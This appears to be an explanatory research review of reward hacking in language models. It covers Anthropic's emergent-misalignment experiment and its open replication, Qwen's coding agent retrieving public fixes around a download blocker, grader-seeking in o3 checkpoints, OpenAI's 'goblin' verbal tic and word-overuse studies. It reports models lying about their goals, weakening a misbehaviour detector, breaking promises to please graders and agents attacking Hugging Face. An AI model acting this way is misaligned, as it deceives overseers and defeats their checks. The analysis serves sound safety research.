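| 0 | 1 | 7 | +2.65 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | +1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a problem is too hard for the model to solve, training reinforces only cheating, and does so strongly. Training doesn't reinforce cheating on problems the model always solves, because every advantage is zero.

Training can reinforce cheating only if the model sometimes tries it, so researchers who want to study the consequences of cheating have a reason to tell the model about flaws in the tests first. Even rare cheating may be enough for the habit to grow. If one answer in 1,000 cheats, about eight in every 1,000 groups of eight answers will contain an example.

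### Anthropic's experiment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as a chatbot.

In their March 2026 replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom taught the model about the flaws in one of two ways. They either described the flaws in the prompt or continued the model's pretraining on synthetic documents about them, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. The standard set of documents neither stressed nor played down a connection between cheating and other bad behaviour.

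The model then went through reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's own training pipeline, and it learned to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to share its developers' aims. When one user asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it prepared a lie about wanting to help people. It also produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour when researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself.

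Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow fault leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. The model was rewarded for passing tests, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic neither trained nor instructed it to deceive anyone. This transfer is broader than an agent running right in a new level, because the behaviour that spread was different from the rewarded behaviour.

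Anthropic next tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. This is only partial evidence that the misalignment persists through further training, because the training may have had little influence outside conversations like the ones it used.

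### Permission to cheat

Changing the prompt during training had a larger effect. Strict warnings against cheating made the model much more misaligned, while encouraging cheating sharply reduced misalignment. Anthropic calls the permissive versions *inoculation prompts* and says it already uses them in training Claude, as a backstop in case some cheating goes undetected.

One explanation is that a model is following instructions when it cheats with permission, but practising disobedience when it cheats after a warning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment involves a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and permission could prevent that step. But Rogero cautions that why inoculation works is poorly understood, and that other researchers have found gaps in the method.

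Whatever the explanation, the result shows that reward alone does not determine how a learned behaviour spreads. GRPO gives a cheating answer the same advantage whether or not the prompt allowed cheating, but the model can still learn different things in the two cases because training changes its response to a particular prompt.

### Real environments, supplied knowledge

The environments in this experiment came from a production pipeline, but the model was experimental and had learned about their flaws from the researchers. The study therefore cannot show how often an ordinary model would discover those flaws.

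Golechha and colleagues defend the design as realistic because documents about reward hacking could easily get into pretraining data and may already have done so. This is a fair point about whether models have access to such information. But in training data drawn from the whole internet, these documents would be mixed with a vast amount of other text, and in their replication, models could have information about a flaw and hardly ever exploit it.

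Before reinforcement learning, models trained on the synthetic documents mentioned the specific flaws in 25 to 30 percent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent for untreated models. But when the prompt gave no hint, they cheated on programming problems very rarely, and the untreated models never did. The documents thus led to occasional cheating, which has to occur before training can reinforce it.

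### An open replication

Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute could not inspect Anthropic's models or environments, so they rebuilt the experiment with open ones. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. They chose competitive programming problems as the tasks and deliberately made the test system vulnerable to three kinds of cheating. These were toy environments, although the models were far larger than the networks that played CoinRun.

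The cheating replicated well, but for some models it depended on how they were given knowledge of the flaws. When the prompt described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them, all four learned to exploit them under most of the KL penalties tested. When the models knew about the flaws only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

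The difficulty of the problems also mattered. Cheating became more consistent after the researchers removed easy problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5 percent of those that remained. We would expect this from the advantages in the table above.

Broad misalignment replicated less well. The next table covers the four document-trained runs that learned to cheat. In the first test, the model can frame a colleague, and in the second, it can disrupt a monitoring system. The overall score also includes two sets of questions on which all four runs scored 7.5 percent or less.

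| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Overall misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall scores depend heavily on the first test, so a single average would make the 7-billion-parameter model look somewhat misaligned in general, when it mostly failed in one kind of situation. The overall scores also equal the sum of four test results divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers dropped still count as zeros.

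The researchers also trained comparison models in the same way, but with the flaws removed. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model, which is good evidence that learning to cheat contributed to its misalignment. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its comparison model also became slightly more misaligned without any opportunity to cheat.

Training on the synthetic documents caused some misalignment even before reinforcement learning. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B scored significantly worse after this training, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect in its model. Part of the misalignment in a document-trained model may therefore come from training on text about cheating rather than from reward.

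Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six prompt wordings that the researchers tried, and did so soonest when the prompt asked it to. The wording had some effect on misalignment, but the pattern was also less clear than in Anthropic's results.

Golechha and colleagues unexpectedly found that in a few runs with a higher KL penalty, the models still cheated but more often described an honest attempt at the problem in their written reasoning. These models also showed less misalignment than models trained without the penalty. Because they compared so few runs, the researchers do not claim to have established the cause. If the effect is real, the penalty could make a model's cheating harder to detect from its reasoning.

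Golechha and colleagues propose several explanations for the weaker transfer but have not tested them. With only three flaws to exploit, a model could memorize three tricks without learning anything more general. Open models may also associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of being a particular character. The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge of misalignment than Anthropic did. They made this change after finding that the original criteria counted some gibberish and confusion as malicious.

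### A shortcut that nobody supplied

Neither study shows a model discovering a flaw for itself during production training. The Qwen Team reports a case that comes much closer. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a released programming model with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. The team trained it on tasks made from real software repairs on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The model receives the code as it was before the repair, and its reward depends on passing tests that distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one.

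When a coding task uses a bug that has already been fixed, the original fix is often still public, so an agent that finds it can pass without understanding the bug. Earlier researchers had noticed that the project files supplied with these tasks could contain later versions of the code, including the fix. The Qwen Team removed this information, but later in reinforcement learning the agent began trying to retrieve the fix from the internet, by several routes the team had not blocked.

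The team added a rule that blocked commands combining a link to a code repository with a way to download from it. The agent also received a message explaining what was prohibited. Cutting off the internet entirely would have prevented legitimate work too, because programmers need it to install software and read documentation.

The report plots the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, during training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to look up correct solutions as it became more capable, so its score no longer measured only its own programming. The team inspected samples of the agent's work with the blocker in place and judged that cheating was "effectively eliminated". The average number of steps the agent took on a task also rose from 50 to 130 during training. This could reflect longer honest attempts, but agents can take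 more steps for other reasons.

Rogero presents these curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. The team's description supports his interpretation, but the team did not publish the share of answers that involved cheating at each stage, and that share cannot be worked out from benchmark scores. Cheating increased with capability in this run, but this is not a general rule, since comparisons across models give mixed results.

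This is still stronger evidence of acquisition in a production system than the Anthropic experiment, because the flaw was accidental and the team was trying to prevent cheating when the new methods appeared. Nobody set out to teach the agent these methods, though it may have read about similar tricks in its pretraining data, which included a lot of material from GitHub.

The case gives little evidence about whether the cheating would persist, because the blocker removed the opportunity to cheat and the team does not report what the trained agent would do with the blocker off. This matters because the team transferred the skills of this agent and other specialists into the released model through *distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. Distillation could also have transferred a habit of copying repairs.

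### Following the grader against the user

An agent that copies repairs may have learned a trick for one kind of task. It may also have learned, more generally, to do whatever its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) calls this general tendency *reward-seeking* and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

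Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves like one that tries to help its user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The coin agent posed a similar problem, which training on levels with the coin elsewhere solved. That remedy fails here because the grader determines the reward, so the model that follows the grader scores higher on any training task where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

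Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs about the grader, then checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, since a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test.

Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show whom it is trying to please. Suppose the documents convince a model that the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python, and the model starts using it more. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like that style too. In early trials, models did assume that one party shared another's preference.

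The *contrastive* design makes the two parties disagree. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims. In the first copy, the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the alternative. In the second, these preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy)

If the first copy uses f in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is +40 percentage points, which means the model tends to follow the grader's preference. The gap would be negative if the model tended to follow users' preferences, and zero if it used f equally often regardless of what either party preferred. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

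The researchers applied this method to four *checkpoints*, versions saved at successive stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of programming style in 14 evaluations. These put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

The gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. It should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase in the grader's favour was clear in short Python tasks, but mixed in a test based on longer programming exercises and in another that combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

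### Honesty that depends on the grader

Programming style is harmless by itself, so Højmark and colleagues ran a second test in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
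|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to this 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents told it OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed at all costs. Its honesty in that condition is poor evidence of how it would behave under a different grader.

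In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general. This side effect is one reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model. A second evaluation, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also found a small gap between the copies early in training and a large one later.

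### From cheating on tests to pleasing graders

Højmark and colleagues used the same method to test whether learning to cheat makes a model more responsive to graders in general. They compared the original versions of two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, with versions that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by interfering with the tests. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 in Kimi.

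The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned, so the models' increased response to the grader is evidence that they had acquired something broader than a few tricks. It also supports the idea that a proxy can transfer from one rewarded behaviour to others, as it did when the model from Marks and colleagues exploited flaws left out of its training. But the effect varies greatly in strength, as the difference between 86 and 15 shows.

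The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The unmodified model had already leaned towards the grader, and the training shifted it towards users without fully reversing that preference. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for identifying whom a single version tries to please.

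The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and fine-tuning method extensively before the measurements became reliable, and fine-tuning could have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. They examined several other explanations for the rise, such as longer reasoning in later checkpoints, but none accounted for it. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the results do not show how strongly the released version of o3 would follow a grader.

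In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organization METR, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

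## The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, some users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors, and Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

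A 175 percent increase multiplies a rate by 2.75, so a word that had appeared in 4 of every 100,000 answers would appear in 11. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced most of it to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose that changed the system prompt. The prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly distributed if they came from an internet trend.

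OpenAI suspected that the metaphors came from training its models to follow personality prompts. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for rollouts with either word. Over the course of training, use of the words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

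OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Seventy-eight times as many goblins

OpenAI's two shares imply how much more often "goblin" appeared in a Nerdy response than in any other:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Suppose a million responses contained 3,000 mentions. The total is invented, but the shares are OpenAI's.

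| | Responses | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 2,000 | 80 |
| All others | 975,000 | 1,000 | 1.03 |

A different total would change both rates but leave the ratio at 78. OpenAI reports shares and percentage changes but not how often answers contained a goblin, so a regular user of the Nerdy personality might have seen one every day or once a month.

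The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because it also reflects the prompt, which asked for playful language, and perhaps the users, since people who chose a nerdy chatbot may have talked more about fantasy games. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. This helps rule out the users as the cause, since they presumably went on asking about the same things. In the example above, if the rate in Nerdy responses had fallen to the rate in the others, total mentions would have gone from 3,000 to about 1,030.

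The prompt alone is also a poor explanation for the growth between models. The magazine PC Gamer gives these figures from OpenAI's chart of goblin mentions by personality:

| Personality | Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Mentions multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Less than 1 |

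OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same Nerdy prompt for both models. If it did, a fortyfold increase must come mainly from differences in their training.

### What the audit of the reward measured

The 76.2 percent figure is a share of datasets and does not measure how much a goblin raised the reward. It would be the same whether a goblin added 0.001 or 0.5 to the average score in those datasets. It also does not show how many datasets there were, since 16 out of 21 and 160 out of 210 both give 76.2 percent. OpenAI gives neither the size of the difference nor the number of datasets.

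If creature words had no effect on the reward, it would have favoured them by chance in about half the datasets. With 21 independent datasets, it would have favoured them in 16 or more about once in 75 audits. With 210, it would almost never have favoured them in 160 or more. So the preference was probably real, and even a small one could have mattered, like the bonus for cooking metaphors in the GRPO example. OpenAI doesn't say which training algorithm it used or how much weight the Nerdy reward had.

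Comparing rollouts for the same task controls for the prompt, which matters because a prompt about fantasy games would produce many goblins whatever the reward. But answers to the same prompt can still differ in other ways, and one that calls a software bug a goblin is probably more playful throughout. OpenAI does not report adding the word to an answer or removing it, so the audit does not establish that adding creature references raised the score, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) claims. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with an equally playful word and score the answer again, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to isolate jargon and flattery.

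The source of the preference is also unclear. Mother Jones says the scores came from human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people, a reward model or another language model produced them.

Even so, learning the habit is a case of reward misspecification, because under the Nerdy prompt the reward tended to score answers with creature metaphors above other answers to the same task. This holds even if the reward actually favoured playfulness, since the designers wanted playful language but presumably not the same joke in thousands of conversations. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, but a reward that scores answers one at a time cannot penalize a joke for being overused across conversations.

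### Growth without the Nerdy prompt

Two rates can grow by the same factor and remain far apart. For example, if "goblin" appeared 780 times per 100,000 training samples with the Nerdy prompt and 10 times without it, tripling both rates would bring them to 2,340 and 30.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 780 | 2,340 | 1,560 |
| Without it | 10 | 30 | 20 |
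| **Gap** | **770** | **2,310** | **1,540** |

Most users would still rarely see a goblin mentioned. But non-Nerdy responses outnumber Nerdy ones by 39 to 1, so at these rates the non-Nerdy responses would account for a third of the additional mentions across ChatGPT.

Equal relative growth also offers a clue about what training changed. A language model gives each possible next token w a score z(w) and converts the scores into probabilities:

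p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v

Suppose "goblin" is a single token and training adds b to its logit regardless of the prompt. While the word is rare, this hardly changes the softmax denominator, so the word's probability is multiplied by about exp(b) with any prompt. If b is 1.1, the probability triples both with and without the Nerdy prompt. If training had taught the model to use the word only with the Nerdy prompt, the rate without that prompt would have stayed about the same. The training samples therefore suggest that the model learned little about limiting the word to the Nerdy prompt.

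In production, however, relative growth suggests that the habit stayed mostly in Nerdy answers, where OpenAI had rewarded it. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions grew about 40-fold in Nerdy answers and 1.6-fold in Default ones, so the ratio between them became about 24 times as large.

OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The samples it tracked may have come from only one part of training, or from a different model, and later training may have made mentions of creatures less common in ordinary answers. The production figures also compare two finished models that could differ in much more than personality training. The habit may have spread most easily to similar styles, which would explain the large increases for Quirky and Friendly. But OpenAI may have trained those personalities with their own rewards, and it doesn't report whether those rewards also favoured creatures.

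The spread of the goblin metaphors to answers written without the Nerdy prompt is harder to classify than how the model learned them, because the Nerdy reward scored only answers written with that prompt. OpenAI meant to change the model's style under one prompt but also changed it under others, which is best described as a failure of scope. Correcting the reward would have kept this particular habit from spreading. But even with a good Nerdy reward, playful language that suits a Nerdy answer could spread to answers where nobody wants it.

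### Shared weights and reused answers

OpenAI's explanation involves two ways the habit could have spread. The first is through the network's weights, which all the personalities share. When training makes "goblin" more likely after a Nerdy prompt, it changes some weights that respond to that prompt and others that respond to casual conversation in general. Changes to these more general weights make the word more likely after other prompts too, within the same training run and without any reuse of outputs.

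The other route is a feedback loop between training stages:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a tic such as "goblin".
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts as SFT examples.
5. Imitating them makes the model still more likely to produce the tic.

Imitation alone tends to copy a habit at the rate found in the examples, so the loop will amplify the habit only if something favours it in each round. Selecting which rollouts to use for SFT could do this. Suppose 4 percent of rollouts contain a goblin, and a developer keeps 60 percent of those and 50 percent of the rest because the reward slightly favours goblins. Goblins will then appear in 4.8 percent of the SFT examples. Further reinforcement learning with the same reward would also amplify the habit.

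The loop also has to spread the habit from one prompt to another. An SFT example pairs an answer with a prompt, so a Nerdy answer that keeps its Nerdy prompt mainly teaches the model how to be nerdy. The habit would spread more directly if the developer removed the personality prompt from the example, or if answers to ordinary prompts already mentioned goblins because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data.

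The parallel growth with and without the Nerdy prompt is evidence for the first route if OpenAI measured it within a single reinforcement learning run, before anyone could have reused the outputs. The SFT search shows that the second route was open to GPT-5.5, but not how much it contributed. Four training runs that differed only in these two ingredients would separate the routes:

| Nerdy reward | Creature words in SFT data | Likely cause of a rise without the Nerdy prompt |
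|---|---|---|
| On | Removed | Shared weights |
| Off | Left in | Reused answers |
| On | Left in | Either or both |
| Off | Removed | Something else |

OpenAI reports no training runs without the Nerdy reward. Even one would help test whether that reward was responsible, because another change during training could have made the model more whimsical under every prompt at once. Outsiders don't have the data to make the comparison themselves.

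GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are excluded, although OpenAI never offered a Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. This is the best evidence of persistence in the case, since the habit appeared in a successor after OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included the Nerdy reward, so the habit may have either persisted without the reward or been learned again from it.

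### Earlier sightings and outside tests

ChatGPT used the words "gremlin" and "goblin" before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, reports a "gremlin" from GPT-4o on 23 November 2024, a year before GPT-5.1. The word became frequent in the blogger's chats in March and April 2025, and "goblin" first appeared there on 27 March, probably also from GPT-4o.

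The blogger suspected that the vocabulary came from Tumblr and Reddit, where users call themselves goblins and gremlins. Both sites reportedly agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI train on their posts, but the blogger could not establish whether those posts were available in time to train the relevant models.

One person's chat history cannot show how common the words were, but it does make it unlikely that the rewards in GPT-5.1's training introduced them. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a reward can only strengthen behaviour the policy already produces at least occasionally. A model that had learned "chaos gremlin" from social media would sometimes have produced the phrase, and the Nerdy reward could then have reinforced it.

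Arena, a platform where people compare models' answers, found in its own traffic that the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" had risen across GPT models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI published its explanation, quotes Arena's confirmation of the rise. Arena's users saw GPT-5.5 without any instruction against mentioning creatures.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes an attempt to reproduce the habit by running each prompt ten times. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins when asked about fantasy and adventure. The post presents this as evidence against human feedback as the cause, and suggests that coding personas might trigger the goblin references.

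These tests were too small to support that conclusion. If a habit appears in 1 answer in 100, ten tries will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A request for a single word also leaves no room for metaphor, where the creatures usually appeared. The tone of the conversation may matter too. Ace Linguist saw no goblins in Codex and suspected this was because the blogger always addressed it in an authoritative voice. One reader of the forum post, who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, got goblins in every other turn after saying they liked a goblin joke.

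The blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. After OpenAI published its post, the forum post was updated to say that he seemed to have been right. OpenAI's account confirms that a reward favoured this style, but not that human raters were responsible.

### Did the fixes reach the cause?

The case became public through the least thorough of OpenAI's fixes, a prompt instruction. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction never to mention them or several other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction was discovered in files that OpenAI had posted on GitHub, and it appeared twice in the same prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* (2026). Wired reported the instruction on 28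 April 2026, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) calls the instruction a workaround, and PC Gamer's writer compared it to a sticking plaster. The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction does not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want to let the creatures "run free".

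OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. Together, these changes address both routes by which the metaphors spread, though they came too late for GPT-5.5. *the goblins are the paperclips* omits them when it describes the fix as asking the model nicely.

OpenAI's post includes no results from a model trained with both fixes, so it doesn't show whether they work. A filter for creature words removes only the tics that someone has identified. If the model's underlying preference was for a certain kind of whimsy, the same training could lead it to overuse another word, and the investigation had already found raccoons and pigeons as well as goblins. Filtering can also remove good examples. OpenAI's finding about frogs suggests that a filter would have to check how each word is used, not just whether it appears.

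### "Nuanced", "delve" and human raters

Other overused words may have a similar origin. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) studied words such as "nuanced" and "underscore" in scientific English. Juzek and Ward had no access to a reward, so they looked for its effects by comparing two released versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The Base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version also went through SFT and preference training with DPO.

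The Base and Instruct versions each continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 that had been cut off halfway. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the Base version did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the human-written second halves.

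Such changes look exaggerated as percentages when a word starts out rare. "Nuanced" increased by more than 8,000 percent but still makes up only about one word in 20,000. The list also includes some words by accident, such as "radar", which the Instruct version had picked up from a few abstracts about radar.

To test whether human preferences could explain the Instruct version's word choices, the researchers asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts with the same content and about the same length, one containing more of the words that version favours. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers who often supply feedback to AI companies. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4 percent of which preferred the abstract with more of those words.

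The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their simple test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gave an estimate of 0.524 with a test statistic of 33.2, which implies a standard error of about 0.016. That statistic measures the distance from zero, but a group with no preference would score 0.5. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, short of the usual threshold for significance.

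The results for "nuanced" also fit the explanation poorly. People chose the version with more favoured words only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Raters may therefore have disliked the word that increased most. Juzek and Ward suggest that it had become conspicuous, as "delve" had before it. Meta's original raters might have felt differently, or SFT might have contributed to the increase. Juzek and Ward say SFT is not known to cause overuse, but comparing Base with Instruct cannot rule it out. Yang and colleagues found that much of their models' sycophancy was present before preference training.

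Juzek and Ward suggest that if raters do prefer such words, it may be because people skimming unfamiliar text take them as a sign of quality. Raters would then be using the words as a proxy for quality before the model learned to do so. OpenAI's investigation gives better evidence of a cause than Juzek and Ward's study, because OpenAI could examine the reward and watch the words it was investigating become more frequent during training. However, Juzek and Ward's data and code are public, so others can check their work.

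Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), points to another way a tic can persist. People publish text written by language models, and developers collect it to train new ones. A developer can filter its own rollouts, as OpenAI did, but web text also contains answers from other companies' models and writing by people who have picked up the models' vocabulary.

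## Do the toy results depend on small scale?

The six cases range from a boat in a video game to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

| Case | Source of the flaw | Model scale | Proxy | Claims supported | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race and simulators | A game's scoring rule; rewards that researchers made faulty | Small networks | Points, mean velocity | Acquisition | Simulators yes, boat race partly |
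| CoinRun | Coin always at the end of the level | Small network | Moving right | Acquisition, transfer | Yes |
| Learned reward models | Errors from ordinary reward-model training | Mostly 1 to 7 billion parameters | Length, jargon | Acquisition; transfer in a model trained to please graders | Partly |
| GPT-4o | An added reward for user approval | Undisclosed | Agreement with the user | Acquisition, with the cause inferred | Behaviour only |
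| Coding tasks | Loopholes in tests, some of them accidental | 7 billion parameters to production models | Passing tests | Acquisition, transfer | Open replications only |
| Goblin metaphors | A reward for a playful style | Undisclosed | Creature words | Acquisition; weaker evidence of transfer and persistence | Behaviour only |

In every case, training strengthened something that correlated with a high score but that the designers had not asked for. But the boat and the chatbot differ in task, reward and number of training stages as well as model size, so comparing them cannot show whether size matters. Studies that keep the task the same and change the model size or the training are more useful.

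### Four versions of the objection

*the goblins are the paperclips* attributes the view that early results were "artifacts of scale" to sceptics in general. The phrase could refer to at least four objections, and different evidence would support each.

One objection to the toy results is that a small network cannot represent the intended objective, so it learns something simpler. Rafailov and colleagues suggested something similar for length bias, though as an explanation of the result and not a reason to dismiss it. If the objection is right, larger networks trained on the same task should learn the objective and rely less on the proxy.

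Another objection is that toy training data are too uniform. In CoinRun the coin never moved, whereas people ask a chatbot for millions of different things. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels made the failure much rarer, which gives the objection some support. Confirming it would require showing that proxies disappear when training data are as varied as a production system's.

The sceptics might also mean that toy rewards are too crude. Points for hitting targets are a poor measure of racing, and a commercial developer can afford a more thorough reward. If crude rewards are the problem, agents should almost stop exploiting the reward once it is thorough.

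Finally, researchers may publish only the most striking failures. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticizes research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers do not share, for relying too heavily on anecdotes. The criticism applies equally to a collection of robot failures. Systematic counts would support it for proxy learning if they showed that exploitation was negligible.

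### Larger networks on the same task

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open models to solve programming problems. They left the tests vulnerable to three tricks, including returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything. The models saw only the problem statements, so they had to discover the tricks themselves. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on a complete set of tests that training did not use.

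| Model size | Hacks at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8% |
| 7 billion | 48% |
| 14 billion | 65% |

This is the opposite of what the capacity objection predicts, and it matches the results from Pan and colleagues' simulators, where larger networks often did more harm. The smallest model may have been too weak to find the tricks. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families ended with similar rates of 45 to 50 percent, so the effect is not limited to one family.

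Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold. Beigi and colleagues list a 32-billion-parameter model in their setup but give no result for it. The 7-billion-parameter model they tested also seems to have lacked the instruction tuning that the largest model had, which may explain part of the last increase.

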